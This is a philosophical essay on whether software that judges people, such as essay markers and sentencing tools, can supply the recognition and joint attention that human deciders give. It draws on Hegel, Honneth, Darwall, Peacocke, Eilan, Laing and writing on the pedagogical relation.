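# Being judged by something that cannot relate to you: recognition, joint attention and the legitimacy of automated decisions about persons

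## The argument and the terms it needs

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or mainly by itself. Employers use software to screen applicants, banks to assess borrowers, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. Most criticism concerns the results. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) lists the familiar complaints of bias, fabricated answers, and the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can say how the system got from the facts to the output. A smaller literature in philosophy and education raises a different objection, that some judgements of persons depend on a relationship between the person judged and the decider, meaning whoever or whatever makes the decision. On this view, a machine cannot take part in that relationship, however accurate its decisions are.

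Suppose a teacher reads a student's essay on the causes of the First World War, gives it 62 out of 100 and writes three comments, one of which is that the paragraph on railway timetables does not support the conclusion. Now suppose software gives the essay the same mark and the same comments, word for word. In both cases the comments are correct, the student reads them with the same care, and the next essay improves by the same amount. Has the student lost anything by getting the comments from software? One answer is no, because a grade and some advice are all that marking is for. The other is yes, because the teacher followed the student's line of thought and replied to the student, and the software did neither.

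The relational objection is older than current language models. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Making the Grade* (2013), an essay on computer marking, argues that computers' mistakes are not the real issue, since professors make mistakes too. It discusses a statement by a group of professionals opposed to machine scoring, who complained that computers cannot measure reasoning, evidence or good sense in writing. That complaint is about measurement, so better software could in principle resolve it, whereas the relational objection is supposed to hold however good the software becomes.

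### The steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Some judgements of persons, such as marking an essay or sentencing a defendant, belong to practices that consist partly in a relationship between the decider and the person judged.
2. That relationship needs mutual awareness: each party is aware of the other as a subject, someone with a point of view, and this is open to both of them.
3. A machine is not aware of anyone as a subject, so it cannot supply its side of the relationship.
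4. When a machine takes over the judgement, therefore, the relationship goes, even if the verdict stays the same.
5. The relationship is valuable in itself, or the decider owes it to the person judged.
6. So automation removes something valuable or owed, even if the verdict is the same.

The opening premise covers only some judgements. Few people would say that anything personal is missing when a speed camera judges how fast a driver was going. Marking, hiring and sentencing may be different, but each needs its own argument. The premise also allows that there is more to these practices than relationships, since a teacher who got on well with every student but graded at random would be a bad marker.

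Mutual awareness is more than one party's awareness of the other. A detective behind a one-way mirror may be fully aware of a suspect as a person with thoughts and fears, but the two have no second-person relation. In such a relation, one relates to someone as "you", a possible partner in communication, and not only as an object of observation. Its simplest form may be joint attention, in which two subjects attend to one thing together and it is open to both that they are doing so, as when a teacher and a student read the same paragraph together.

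The argument depends mostly on the claim that a machine cannot supply its side of the relationship. *Understanding the place and value of GenAI feedback* (Corbin, Tai and Flenady, 2025) argues that generative AI cannot acknowledge a student's effort or vulnerability when it comments on their work, because it cannot make an effort or be vulnerable itself. The same three researchers restate this in *Why We Still Need Teachers*, a post for HERDSA, an Australasian association of university educators. Susienka gives a longer list of what AI lacks, including self-consciousness, emotion and a body like ours, and argues that even if some future system could take moral responsibility for a decision, people would still have to ask whether they may hand their responsibilities to an agent that has no such relationship with them.

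Functionalists reject the premise that an automated system cannot relate to the person it judges. Functionalism is the theory that whether a thing has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made of. The New Atlantis' *Machine Grading and Moral Learning* (2014) explains the theory with the example of a mousetrap, since anything that catches mice, including a cat, equally counts as one. If minds are like that, a system that did everything an attentive reader does would be an attentive reader. Functionalists need not say that any existing system qualifies. But on their view, the premise can say only that systems do not yet relate to people, so the objection could no longer be assumed to hold as the technology improves.

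Writers on the subject often leave the fifth premise unstated. Without it, the argument shows only that automation changes something. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* goes only about that far. It holds that AI tools would alter the human relationship on which learning depends even if designers fixed every technical fault, but that this is "not necessarily an argument against AI". A student too embarrassed to raise a taboo idea with a judgmental teacher, for example, is probably better off asking an AI tutor than going to the internet forum where people usually discuss it.

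### Three conclusions

People who accept the steps go on to draw three conclusions that are easy to confuse:

- The machine's act is not really teaching or assessing.
- The automated decision wrongs the person judged.
- The decider has no right to decide.

*Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era* (2026) comes close to the claim about what teaching is. It grants that AI systems produce useful outputs and support teachers in limited tasks, but argues that teaching is professional judgement grounded in social relationships, which no set of separable procedures can replace. If this is right, an AI tutor is not a teacher. But a textbook is not a teacher either, and giving a student a textbook wrongs nobody. The conclusion about AI tutors matters morally only if somebody promised the student a teacher or the student has a claim to one.

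Susienka goes further, writing in the abstract of *Bearing the Moral Weight* that in some cases a decision by a non-human entity "would itself be an injustice", even if human experts agree that it is the right decision. Susienka relies on duties that already exist. Because of their roles, a judge owes something to the particular defendant and a doctor to the particular patient, and handing the decision to a machine leaves that duty unfulfilled. A definition of teaching or judging is not enough to support this claim about what one party owes another.

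The remaining conclusion is about legitimacy, the decider's entitlement to exercise power over the person judged. A decision can be accurate, fair and popular and still come from someone who was not entitled to make it. A retired historian who finds the student's essay on a train and marks it with great care has treated the student well, but has no authority to enter a grade.

A decision can also be legitimate and still wrong the person it concerns. If a properly appointed judge mocks a defendant while passing the correct sentence, the judge wrongs the defendant, but the sentence still stands. So anyone who claims that a machine, or an institution using one, has no right to decide must show that this right depends on the decider's relationship to the person being judged. Showing that the manner of deciding is insulting is not enough.

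### Reasons that do not depend on results

An instrumental reason favours one way of deciding because it leads to better results, which include learning, confidence and trust as well as correct verdicts. A non-instrumental reason does not depend on results. Many of the reasons educators give for valuing the human relationship are instrumental. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), a study in which teachers and education experts assessed AI tutors, refers to "the relational core of pedagogy" but values it for its effects. It says that Socratic questioning works partly through trust and respect, and that learners without a human mentor take shortcuts more readily. The second reason would no longer apply if a tutoring program could keep learners from taking shortcuts. Glessmer (2026), a writer on university teaching, quotes a newer paper by Corbin, Tai and Flenady, which says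 that when recognition fails, "even the best feedback becomes noise". That is also a prediction about effects, and an experiment could prove it wrong.

Other writers combine instrumental and non-instrumental objections. An essay in Hippo Reads argues that machine marking misunderstands what humans need for their growth, which is an instrumental objection. It also argues that machine marking shows a disregard for those needs, which one could object to even if students grew just as well. Susienka's central claim is non-instrumental, since the threat to dignity is meant to remain even when experts agree with every verdict. But Susienka also makes an instrumental objection in the same article, warning that people who hand over decisions will gradually lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society.

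The identical-verdict test helps separate these strands. It compares a hypothetical human and machine that reach the same verdict, with the same error rate, cost and explanation, to see what difference remains. The test holds the error rate equal because a single matching verdict could be luck. If no difference remains, the case against automation in that setting rests on results and will weaken as software improves.

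The test's supposition must also hold trust constant, because trust affects whether students act on comments. Studies suggest that students trust feedback more when it is labelled as human than when it is labelled as AI (Center for Engaged Learning, 2026). This finding is weak evidence of what anyone owes students, because a student may feel slighted when nobody has slighted them, or feel content with comments from software presented as the teacher.

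The supposition cannot remove the difference between a comment that reports a reader's experience and one that does not. A teacher who writes "I lost the thread here" is reporting something that happened while reading, but if the third premise is right, software that produces the same words is not. The test can hold the wording and usefulness of an explanation constant, and whatever still depends on who is speaking is part of the difference that remains.

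Finding a difference does not settle what to do. Philosophers distinguish a reason that counts in favour of something (a *pro tanto* reason) from what one ought to do all things considered. In Darwall's (2017) example, the likelihood of rain is a reason to take an umbrella, and its being cumbersome is a reason to leave it at home. Both are real reasons, whichever outweighs the other. The loss of a relationship could likewise be a real reason against automated marking and still be outweighed. The faults of human marking are a strong reason on the other side. *‘They want You to Read Their Work’* (2025), on teachers' and students' views of AI in marking, cites research in which judgements vary from one teacher to the next and shift with irrelevant facts about the student, such as class or ethnicity. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that someone from a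 group with a history of biased treatment might reasonably prefer a machine.

### Recognition and the two kinds of respect

Most writers call the missing element recognition, which means treating someone as a person with standing and a point of view, in a way that the person can return. The idea comes largely from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who held that human self-consciousness itself depends on recognition, as Honneth (1998) summarises him in *Recognition*. Hegel's best-known illustration, in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* of 1807, is a fight between two people, each of whom wants the other to acknowledge him as free. One gives in and becomes the other's slave. The winner still doesn't get what he wanted because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* explains, the acknowledgement now comes from someone he does not count as a competent judge. Recognition is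 worth having only from someone whose standing one accepts in turn. Praise from software may be worth even less than praise from the slave, who was a subject all along and whose standing the master wrongly denied.

The German philosopher Axel Honneth turned Hegel's idea into a social theory. In *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition* (1995), he describes three forms of recognition, each of which supports a way of relating to oneself. Love and friendship give a person basic self-confidence, equal rights give self-respect, and esteem for what someone contributes gives self-esteem. A grade seems to be a matter of esteem, which Honneth distinguishes from respect for persons, a distinction he borrows from the American philosopher Stephen Darwall.

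In "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), Darwall asks how everyone can have a claim to respect if some people deserve it and others do not. Lingle, in *Rethinking Respect*, sets out the solution, which is to distinguish two kinds of respect. *Recognition respect* is a disposition to give some fact its proper weight in deciding what to do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of a dentist: to respect someone's role as a dentist is to give due weight to their being one, and to respect someone as a person is to give due weight to their being a person. A nurse who asks an abusive patient for consent before an injection shows recognition respect without thinking well of him. *Appraisal respect* is thinking well of someone for their merits, and it comes in degrees. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, illustrates the difference with the footballer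 Andy Robertson. Someone who does not care about football can accept that Robertson is an outstanding left-back and be indifferent to it, but cannot be indifferent in the same way to the fact that he is an agent with a life of his own to direct.

A mark of 62 expresses appraisal. Strictly, Darwall's term covers moral character and qualities that bear on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), so a mark for a history essay is closer to esteem, but both come in degrees. The relational argument cannot rest on appraisal alone, because the identical-verdict test assumes that teacher and software give the essay the same grade. Appraisal alone would also wrongly imply that the weakest students lose least from automation, since an essay that earns 20 gets little esteem from any marker. Recognition does not come in degrees. The student with 20 has the same claim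 as the student with 90 to a marker who reads the essay as someone's attempt to say something and who would have to answer if the student asked why it failed.

Recognition may not have to come from the marker's own state of mind. Humphries argues that it consists largely in social arrangements that actually let people hold those with power over them to account, and that being seen in the right light by the powerful is not enough. On that view, a student whose essay was marked by software might still have most of what recognition requires if she has a working appeal to a human panel, while a student whose kindly teacher answers to nobody might have rather little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of recognition also broadly agree that institutions can disrespect people, because institutions express the attitudes of those who design and maintain them. A defender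 of automated marking can then say that the university recognises the student and that the software is only one of its instruments.

Lingle, by contrast, argues that respecting someone's rights can be mere behaviour, and that it derives from a fuller attitude, an inclination to see things from another person's perspective because one values it. Lingle's example is a philosopher who works hard to understand what a colleague thinks and why, and finds that the colleague's points stay with him. That is a fair description of reading an essay well, and no appeals procedure provides such a reading. But the philosopher takes less trouble over others whom he judges to be just as good, so it is hard to see how every student could have a claim to be read this way.

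## Two people looking at the moon: what joint attention is and whether a machine can share it

Two neighbours chatting outside notice a low harvest moon and look at it together. In *Joint Attention and the Second Person*, the philosopher Naomi Eilan asks what changes when two people who were each looking at the moon begin to look at it jointly. If the neighbours had watched from separate windows, there would have been two relations, each between one person and the moon. Outside, a single relation connects both neighbours and the moon, and both are aware that they are looking together. If joint attention is the simplest form of mutual awareness, we can test the premise that a machine cannot supply its side of that awareness by working out what each neighbour contributes.

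Siposova and Carpenter, in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, complain that after more than forty years of work, researchers still agree surprisingly little on what joint attention is. Some writers use the term whenever two creatures look at the same thing. Philosophers who study joint attention usually mean something stronger, which includes the openness.

The psychologist Jerome Bruner made joint attention a research subject in the 1970s, while studying how children learn to talk. Infants begin to attend jointly at around nine to twelve months, according to *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?* (Laing, 2026). Psychologists have also seen infants share looks and smiles over interesting sights at six months, so the ability probably develops gradually. Laing quotes the psychologist Henrike Moll, who calls joint attention "the birthplace of perspectival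 knowledge", meaning that it is where children first learn that other people have points of view. Because joint attention begins so early, an account of it has to describe something a baby could do.

### Sharing an experience without sharing a response

In another of Eilan's examples, university administrators are giving a pep talk about the institution's "entrepreneurial gene". A bored lecturer looks up from doodling and catches a colleague's eye. In one version, they can see from a brief deadpan look that they think the same of the talk. In another, the lecturer expects embarrassment or despair, but the colleague looks enthusiastic. Their responses now differ, but it is still clear to both what they are hearing together. Eilan concludes that people can share a perceptual experience without sharing a response to it, and that joint attention strictly concerns only the experience. If the colleague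 stares blankly through the lecturer, they share nothing, although both can hear every word.

The distinction matters for judgements of persons because those who make them often disagree with the people they judge. A student may think the paragraph on railway timetables is the best part of the essay, while the teacher thinks it irrelevant. The two can still attend to it jointly, and a low mark does not end that relationship, whereas software does not establish one with the student by praising the paragraph.

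Eilan also describes a video, studied by Maria Nunez, of a blind and deaf child playing with her mother. The child feels her mother's arms to check that her mother is facing her and ready to play. The mother brings a toy close for the child to feel. The child picks it up, then briefly lifts one of her mother's arms so that she can touch the toy again. She keeps checking her mother's arms and puts a hand on her mother's chest to feel her breath as she speaks. The child smiles and makes excited sounds.

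When a mother mostly sees a toy and her child feels it, Eilan argues, they share the relation that each has to the toy, not a sensation. If so, taking in the world through a camera and a microphone does not by itself rule a machine out of joint attention. But Eilan also assumes naive realism, the theory that perceiving a thing puts a conscious subject in direct contact with it, so that its properties shape what the subject's experience is like. If a machine is not conscious, it has no such experience to share.

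### Being aware that the other is aware

Joint attention requires more than each person seeing what the other is looking at. Peacocke (2002), in *Joint Attention*, imagines two people facing each other through a thick pane of glass. Each wrongly believes it is a one-way mirror that only he can see through. Each sees an animal off to one side and sees the other looking at it, but neither thinks the other can see him, so they are not openly attending to it together.

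The natural repair is to add that each perceives the other's perceiving. If the neighbours are Ann and Ben, the additions begin like this:

- Ann perceives that she and Ben are looking at the moon.
- Ann perceives that Ben perceives this.
- Ann perceives that Ben perceives that she perceives it.

The list has no end, and Ben needs a matching one. If we stop it early, cases where people hide their awareness from each other count as joint attention again. In an example of Laing's, Jane watches John watching a spaniel, John covertly notices, Jane notices that he has noticed, and they carry on without ever meeting each other's eyes. They satisfy several items on the list but are still not watching the dog together.

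If the list concerned knowledge, its length might be harmless. Peacocke borrows a joke from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, who trusts that every Oxford philosophy don knows that his mother's mother never married Mussolini. The dons have presumably never thought about it, but each could infer it at once. By contrast, a person perceives something only by being in a conscious state with that content, and nobody looking at the moon is in endlessly many such states.

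Peacocke's solution is to replace the endless perceptions with the possibility of having them. A situation has *mutual open-ended perceptual availability* for two people if, whenever one of them perceives that it holds, or perceives that the other perceives it, and so on, the other could perceive that too. Ann need not notice that Ben has noticed her noticing, as long as the evidence is there for her to see. Two people, x and y, then attend jointly to an object o if and only if:

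- (a) x and y are attending to o;
- (b) each is aware that their attention to o has mutual open-ended perceptual availability;
- (c) each is aware that this whole state, (a) to (c), exists.

Condition (b) requires awareness because availability alone is not enough. Someone who is surprised and delighted to discover that another person has noticed what he is looking at is only on the way to joint attention. Condition (c) rules out the case where Ann has this awareness but believes, because somebody told her so, that Ben lacks it.

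Condition (c) mentions itself, which looks circular. Peacocke replies that a thought can refer to itself harmlessly, as when a lazy person who has at last begun to think about a problem thinks, "This thinking is coming too late." To show how one self-referring statement can do the work of an endless list, he imagines an encyclopedia, E, with an entry, C, which reads: Rome is Italy's capital, and E contains this entry. He assumes that E is committed to whatever its commitments imply. Then:

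1. E contains C, so E is committed to C.
2. C implies that E contains C, and therefore that E is committed to C.
3. So E is committed to the claim that E is committed to C.
4. Repeating the reasoning on step 3 adds another layer, and so on for ever.

If the entry stated only that Rome is the capital and that E contains the information that Rome is the capital, the series would not get going. Unlike an encyclopedia's contents, people's awareness does not automatically extend to everything it implies. But once Ann and Ben meet (c), they can reach any particular level, given enough patience and intelligence.

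Many philosophers and psychologists object that babies cannot do this. Laing reports that the little evidence available suggests children can attribute beliefs about beliefs only from about the age of six. Peacocke partly answers the objection by arguing that experience can have a structure that the person cannot describe. For example, people can see a shape as a diamond, which involves seeing it as symmetrical about the lines that bisect its angles, without being able to say so. But this falls well short of showing that a one-year-old can be aware of someone else's awareness of their shared awareness.

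### Campbell, Eilan and Laing

The philosopher John Campbell avoids the difficulty by treating joint attention as basic. As Eilan explains his view, "x and y are jointly attending to z" describes a primitive relation of conscious experience between two people and a thing, one that isn't built out of anything simpler. Ben is part of Ann's experience, as the moon is, so she could not have that experience without him. A baby can stand in this relation without a theory of other minds. Campbell also argues that people who coordinate an attack on a target do not first reason through levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge, and he doubts that any finite number of levels would make the attack rational. For him, joint attention explains both the coordinated action and any later thoughts about who knows what.

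The drawback of Campbell's account is that it explains little about how the two people are related. He says the other person is there "as co-attender", and Peacocke asks what this word could mean. If a co-attender is just someone attending to the same thing, the people on either side of the glass qualify. If it is someone attending jointly, the explanation is circular.

Eilan keeps the three-place relation and tries to fill this gap. Her *Second Person Claim* is that co-attenders must stand in a second-person relation, each aware of the other as "you". Her *Communicative Stance Claim* is that, at its most basic, this relation is a readiness to communicate that would make it appropriate to address the other as "you", even if nobody speaks. The child is checking for this readiness when she feels her mother's arms. In joint attention, the readiness concerns something both people perceive, so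 either could say "look at that" and the other would understand.

Eilan uses a supermarket example to show how little this demands. Someone tells a shopper, "You are trailing sugar on the floor," and the shopper understands only if he thinks, "I am trailing sugar." On Peacocke's account, the speaker has to think about the shopper's way of thinking of himself and intend him to use it. On Eilan's account, the speaker can think "you" and leave the "I" thought to the shopper, so neither has to keep both in mind.

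Laing thinks that this is still too vague. In the version of the paper that he discusses, Eilan treats communication as a kind of connection and says that co-attenders must feel connected. Laing asks why this would not include two strangers who covertly admire each other across a cocktail lounge, each aware of the other's admiration. He also describes two security guards watching a regular shoplifter on CCTV, hoping to catch him stealing. They seem to be attending jointly, and it is hard to see why they would need an emotional bond. The guards are a good counterexample to the claim about feeling connected, but not to the more modest claim about readiness to communicate, since either guard would be ready to say, "There he goes."

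The psychologists Malinda Carpenter and Kristin Liebal offer a more definite account, comparing the looks people exchange during joint attention to tiny remarks, such as "Isn't that great?" Laing objects that, on the standard philosophical analysis of making a remark, the baby would have to recognise that the adult intends her to recognise the adult's intention, which brings back the problem of layers.

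Laing starts instead from eye contact. Looking at someone is a way of acting on them, because a person who notices another's gaze can look back or studiously look away, but cannot carry on as before. When Ann and Ben shake hands, they perform one action that neither can do alone, whereas if Ann touches Ben's hand while he touches her head, they perform two. Eye contact is like the handshake because each person's attention holds the other's. One of them can then direct the other to the moon by looking or pointing, and a further exchange of looks makes the moon part of what is open between them. A baby can do all this without working out anyone's intentions. Laing cites an experiment in which three-day-old infants preferred to look at faces turned as if to make eye contact. The account also explains what is missing in the spaniel case, where John and Jane avoid each other's eyes.

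The pane of glass case is harder for Laing to answer, because the two people could gaze into each other's eyes while each is convinced that the other cannot see him. Laing can say that this is not eye contact in his sense, since neither feels the other's gaze. But then he has to maintain that feeling someone's gaze is simpler than believing that they can see you, which may well be true of babies. The case of the blind and deaf child also shows that eyes are not essential. Laing limits his account to vision and assumes that it will extend to the other senses. The child's hands on her mother's arms would be a natural place to begin extending it.

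### Robots, assistants and video calls

Roboticists took up this question early. In *The challenges of joint attention*, Kaplan and Hafner (2006) argue that two robots looking at the same coffee cup are not necessarily attending to it jointly. A sudden noise may have made both turn, or one may have learned by trial and error that looking where the other looks often reveals something interesting, while the other takes no notice of the first. Even if each robot has the information that the other is looking at the same toy bunny, they are not attending jointly if one is looking in order to play with the bunny and the other was attracted only by its colour.

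Kaplan and Hafner define joint attention as a collaboration between agents with intentions that each aim to attend to the same aspect of the world. It depends on four skills: detecting what another agent is attending to, directing that agent's attention, coordinating with it, for example by taking turns, and understanding its behaviour in terms of goals and plans. Because Kaplan and Hafner require an understanding of intentions, they place the full ability at about eighteen months of age, later than Laing does. By 2006 a robot called Robovie could point at objects and make mutual eye contact with a person, and other robots had learned to follow a human gaze. No system had achieved joint attention, and researchers had made the least progress on understanding intentions.

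An AI assistant with live video and voice can do much more. Suppose Ann is alone, points her phone at the moon and says, "Look at that." The assistant remarks on the colour, explains why the moon seems so big near the horizon, and suggests tilting the phone to catch a planet beside it. It responds to what interests her, redirects her attention, takes turns and guesses what she wants to know, so it has a working version of all four skills. It may even have intentions by Kaplan and Hafner's standard, though they point out that the standard is low enough for many self-regulating devices to meet.

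The philosophers' accounts are harder to satisfy. The table compares the assistant with a robot that only follows a person's gaze and with a human on a video call.

| Account | Gaze-following robot | Assistant with live video and voice | Person on a video call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacocke | No, since it is not aware that anything is open | Only if it is aware of the shared situation, beyond keeping track of it | Yes, while the connection works |
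| Campbell | No, since gaze-following is not the joint relation | Only if it has experience | Yes, if seeing a thing on a screen is a way of perceiving it |
| Eilan | No, since it is not ready to communicate | Depends on whether readiness to reply is enough | Yes |
| Laing | No, since only one side's attention is caught | Not by eye contact, since a phone has no gaze | Yes, if voices and nods can do the work of eye contact |

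The many layers in Peacocke's conditions make them hard for babies to meet, but they are no obstacle to a language model, which can produce "Ann knows that I know that she is looking at the moon" as easily as any other sentence. If the assistant fails to meet the conditions, it is because (b) and (c) require awareness, and a system might keep track of all these facts without being aware of any of them. On Campbell's account, no list of skills could establish whether the assistant shares attention, since skills are at most a result of joint attention.

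Eilan's account is the most open to dispute. The assistant's makers designed it to reply, and Ann would naturally call it "you". But suppose she says, "You've got the wrong planet." If this is like the sugar case, the assistant has to think, "I've got the wrong planet." It will produce those words and correct its answer, but the two sides disagree about whether it has thought anything about itself, as the shopper has.

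A video call is a useful comparison with the assistant because it puts a person behind the same screen. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Joint Attention*, a review of a collection of essays, asks whether people in North America and Europe could attend jointly to the moon by texting each other about it. Video is a clearer case. Ann can turn her phone towards the moon while Ben watches on his, and each hears the other almost at once. Their eyes do not quite meet, because each looks at the face on the screen and not into the lens. If the connection fails and Ann goes on talking to a frozen picture, the openness is lost, because she thinks Ben can see what she sees and he cannot. While the connection works, though, Ben is a co-attender on most of the accounts, so distance and screens cannot be what stops the assistant from being one.

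Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, try to describe recognition between people and robots without assuming that robots have experience. In their account, the person and the robot identify each other as possible partners and confirm this with a greeting or a slight change of movement. Each then lets the other influence what it does, and they take turns leading, as two people do when they carry something heavy together. They are equals only in the task. At the time, Brinck and Balkenius knew of no robot that fully met their requirements, but they thought robots could already perform all the necessary behaviour.

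Brinck and Balkenius call their account of recognition deflationary because it leaves out personal and moral involvement. They leave it out on moral grounds, because cute robots that imitate feelings encourage people to form attachments the robots cannot return. Drawing on Honneth's three forms of recognition, they argue that such robots can harm a user's self-confidence, self-respect or self-esteem, and they blame the designers. Their account uses "recognition" in a thinner sense, which suits tasks such as carrying furniture, so it does not refute the premise that a machine cannot recognise the person it judges. A robot examiner could take turns perfectly with a candidate and still not recognise the candidate in the sense the relational argument requires.

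### If nobody knows whether machines have experience

Much therefore depends on what "aware" means. For a functionalist, assistants that register what their users are looking at and use that information in the right ways may already be aware of it. Campbell and Eilan mean conscious experience, so on their accounts an assistant is a co-attender only if it has conscious experience. Kaplan and Hafner found the same division among roboticists. Some expected that machines would one day share experiences as humans do, while others held that only living organisms can have goals and intentions and that machines merely simulate them. The question is still unsettled. Strasser (2024) argues that AI systems increasingly occupy a middle ground between persons and mere machines, for which philosophers have no term.

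Anyone who relies on the premise that a machine is not aware of anyone as a subject must then treat it as probable at best. But another argument does not need that premise. Joint attention has to be open to both parties. Suppose the assistant does have experience, but Ann doesn't know whether it does. She is like someone who cannot tell whether the glass in front of her is a one-way mirror. Somebody may be looking back from the other side, but this is not open to her. Her doubt alone would then prevent mutual awareness, whether or not machines have experience.

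Nobody proves that a neighbour is conscious before looking at the moon with him, and babies never raise the question. But Ann has no real doubt that Ben is conscious, whereas she may have a serious and reasonable doubt about software. A stronger objection is that the argument depends on present conditions. If people came to have good grounds for thinking that some machines were conscious, it would no longer apply to those machines.

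### From joint attention to respect

Even if machines cannot attend jointly, critics of automation have to show that a person judged without joint attention has been denied something that matters. Joint attention and respect can each occur without the other, so critics cannot assume that what the person was denied is respect, the obvious candidate.

Joint attention is not sufficient for respect. For example, a bully might take a boy's drawing, hold it up in front of him and slowly tear it in half while watching his face. On every account in the table, both are attending jointly to the drawing, because their eyes meet, the bully is ready to talk about the drawing, and each is aware that the other sees what is happening. The bully wants the boy to see it, since tearing up the drawing in secret would not humiliate him.

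The bully acknowledges that the boy is a subject, because there would be no point in humiliating a table. But he does not give that fact its proper weight, so he shows the boy no recognition respect. If we say that the bully is not really relating to the boy as "you", we build respect into the second-person relation from the start, and then the relation between two neighbours looking at the moon can no longer explain where respect comes from.

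Respect may not require joint attention either. Suppose an editor reads a first novel twice, rejects it, and writes the novelist two pages about what she was trying to do and where it went wrong, inviting her to reply. They have never met and never attend to the manuscript together, yet the editor has treated her with respect. The letter does address her as "you", but Eilan accepts that people can stand in second-person relations without attending jointly. Gilbert (2007), in *Mutual Recognition, Common Knowledge, and Joint Attention*, also distinguishes mutual recognition from joint attention.

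A defender of joint attention could say that only someone who had looked at toys and the moon with other people as a baby could write such a letter. That is plausible if children first learn about points of view through joint attention. But it would show only that people need joint attention to become capable of respect, not that every respectful act involves it. A language model has had no such childhood, but the defender would need a further argument to show that nothing else could make it capable of respect.

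Much official judging happens while the person being judged is absent, so it is more like writing a letter than like looking at the moon together. A teacher marks essays at home in the evening, and a judge reads the file before the defendant enters the room. Whether a person or a program does the reading, nobody is attending jointly with the student or the defendant. So if a program and a teacher write the same comments on an essay, joint attention cannot be the difference between them.

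## A tutor reading with a class: does teaching require a relationship?

Teachers usually mark essays alone, but in class they and their students often attend to the same thing at the same time, so if joint attention matters anywhere in education, it should matter there.

Lewin and Waterman-Evans (2024), in *Joint attention, the pedagogical relation, and pedagogical tact in the age of digital education*, describe a university seminar that one of them attended as a student. The tutor handed out photocopies of a Hindu scripture, "The Lord (Eesha Upanishad)", and said only that there was one each. The student was wondering whether to start reading when the tutor put on his glasses and became absorbed in his own copy. The chatter died away and the others began to read. The opening lines, about how perfect comes from perfect, baffled the student, who looked up just as the tutor did. Their eyes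 met, the tutor smiled wryly and went back to the page, and the student read on with more curiosity than before.

Lewin and Waterman-Evans explain the scene using the literary theorist Yves Citton's idea of joint attention, which he defines as "being attentive to what the other pays ...". Citton thinks of attention as something that forms between people, as well as a scarce resource that each person uses. In live joint attention, several people are aware of each other's presence and keep adjusting to what the others are attending to.

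This definition is less demanding than most philosophical accounts of joint attention, because it does not clearly require openness. When the student first copied the tutor, the student was only following the tutor's attention, as someone could from behind a one-way mirror. Once they exchanged glances, it was open to both that they were reading together. Citton calls such small adjustments "infinitesimal but decisive". They may be, but one former student's memory is weak evidence for that, and Lewin and Waterman-Evans accept that anecdotes are not enough.

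### Acting for the student's sake

Theorists in the German tradition often picture teaching as a triangle of teacher, student and subject. The educationist Hermann Nohl concentrated on the side that joins teacher and student, which he called the pedagogical relation. Lewin and Waterman-Evans find five features in his account:

- The teacher is responsible for the student's good, and the student has no matching responsibility for the teacher's.
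- The teacher cares about the person the student may become, as well as the student's present needs.
- The relation aims to make itself unnecessary.
- It calls for tact.
- It rests on love, in the sense of acting for the student's sake.

Software could match some of these. Designers can write a tutoring program that serves a student's long-term interests and withdraws its help as she improves, although a company that sells subscriptions has a reason not to build one. It is harder for software to act for her sake. A vitamin pill does people good without acting for their sake, and a tutoring program may be the same. Whether a tutor acts for a student's sake depends on the tutor's reasons, so measuring her progress cannot reveal it.

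Human teachers have mixed motives too, since they work partly for a salary. Lewin and Waterman-Evans accept this, and argue that acting for someone else's sake can be compatible with self-interest. The tutor in the seminar evidently enjoys the Upanishad and enjoys sharing it. His pleasure helps draw the students in, because they take it as a sign that the text deserves their attention.

Suppose the university replaces him with a lifelike figure on a screen. It looks down at the text, glances up when a student does and smiles wryly, and the students become just as curious. If they think the figure is a person, they are wrong about why it looks absorbed. If they know it is software, they can no longer take its expression as a sign that somebody finds the text worth reading. The expression may still affect them, as canned laughter does. Either way, they lose something even though they learn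 as much.

But a human tutor who is teaching the Upanishad for the fortieth time, and only pretending to be absorbed, also gives the students a false sign. Yet the students still have somebody who notices that they are puzzled and is responsible for helping them. A teacher's love of the subject and awareness of the students are therefore separate goods, and the relational argument depends on the awareness.

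A machine might seem likely to fail at tact, which the German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart described in an 1802 lecture as a quick judgement that suits the individual case and that no general theory can supply. Lewin and Waterman-Evans illustrate tact with a scene from the documentary *Être et avoir* (2002). Georges Lopez, a French primary teacher, sits down among a group of small children, holds up the handwriting of a boy called Jojo and asks each of them what they think. Marie says that it is good, then that it is "a little bit good". The others approve too. Nobody notices that a downstroke is missing, so Lopez points to where it should be.

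A program with a camera and a voice could now do much of this. It could spot the missing stroke, ask questions first, and point the stroke out if the questions failed. So tact, considered as a skill, gives us no permanent reason to prefer a human teacher. Lewin and Waterman-Evans also suggest that Lopez has more at stake than he would in a virtual classroom, because he must share a room with the children afterwards and cannot just turn off the screen. That is true, but it is not obvious why it matters to Jojo, unless it makes Lopez more careful.

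Lewin and Waterman-Evans favour physical presence, though they wonder whether this preference is romantic. Following Citton, they allow that a video call may be enough for joint attention if the picture doesn't freeze and the microphones work. As in Ann and Ben's video call, the screen doesn't prevent joint attention, so the trouble with an automated tutor must be that nobody is reading with the students.

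### Teaching, telling and knowing

In "Teaching, Telling and Technology" (2020), the philosopher David Bakhurst asks what teaching gives the student. *Teaching and knowledge* (Fisher and Tallant, 2023) quotes his answer that if one person teaches another something, the first imparts knowledge and the second acquires it, whether of facts or of how to do something. Bakhurst acknowledges that people talk of teaching falsehoods, but he compares falsehoods to counterfeit money because he calls knowledge the "currency" of teaching.

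Whether a machine could teach, on this account, depends on what it takes to impart knowledge. If reliably causing true beliefs is enough, a good tutoring program imparts knowledge, as does a railway timetable. The program may not if imparting knowledge requires knowing something and vouching for it. *Teaching and Learning*, Bakhurst's (2020) introduction to a journal special issue, also discusses the teacher as "the voice of the discipline". That phrase fits the more demanding reading, because a chemistry teacher who speaks for chemistry does more than pass on facts about it.

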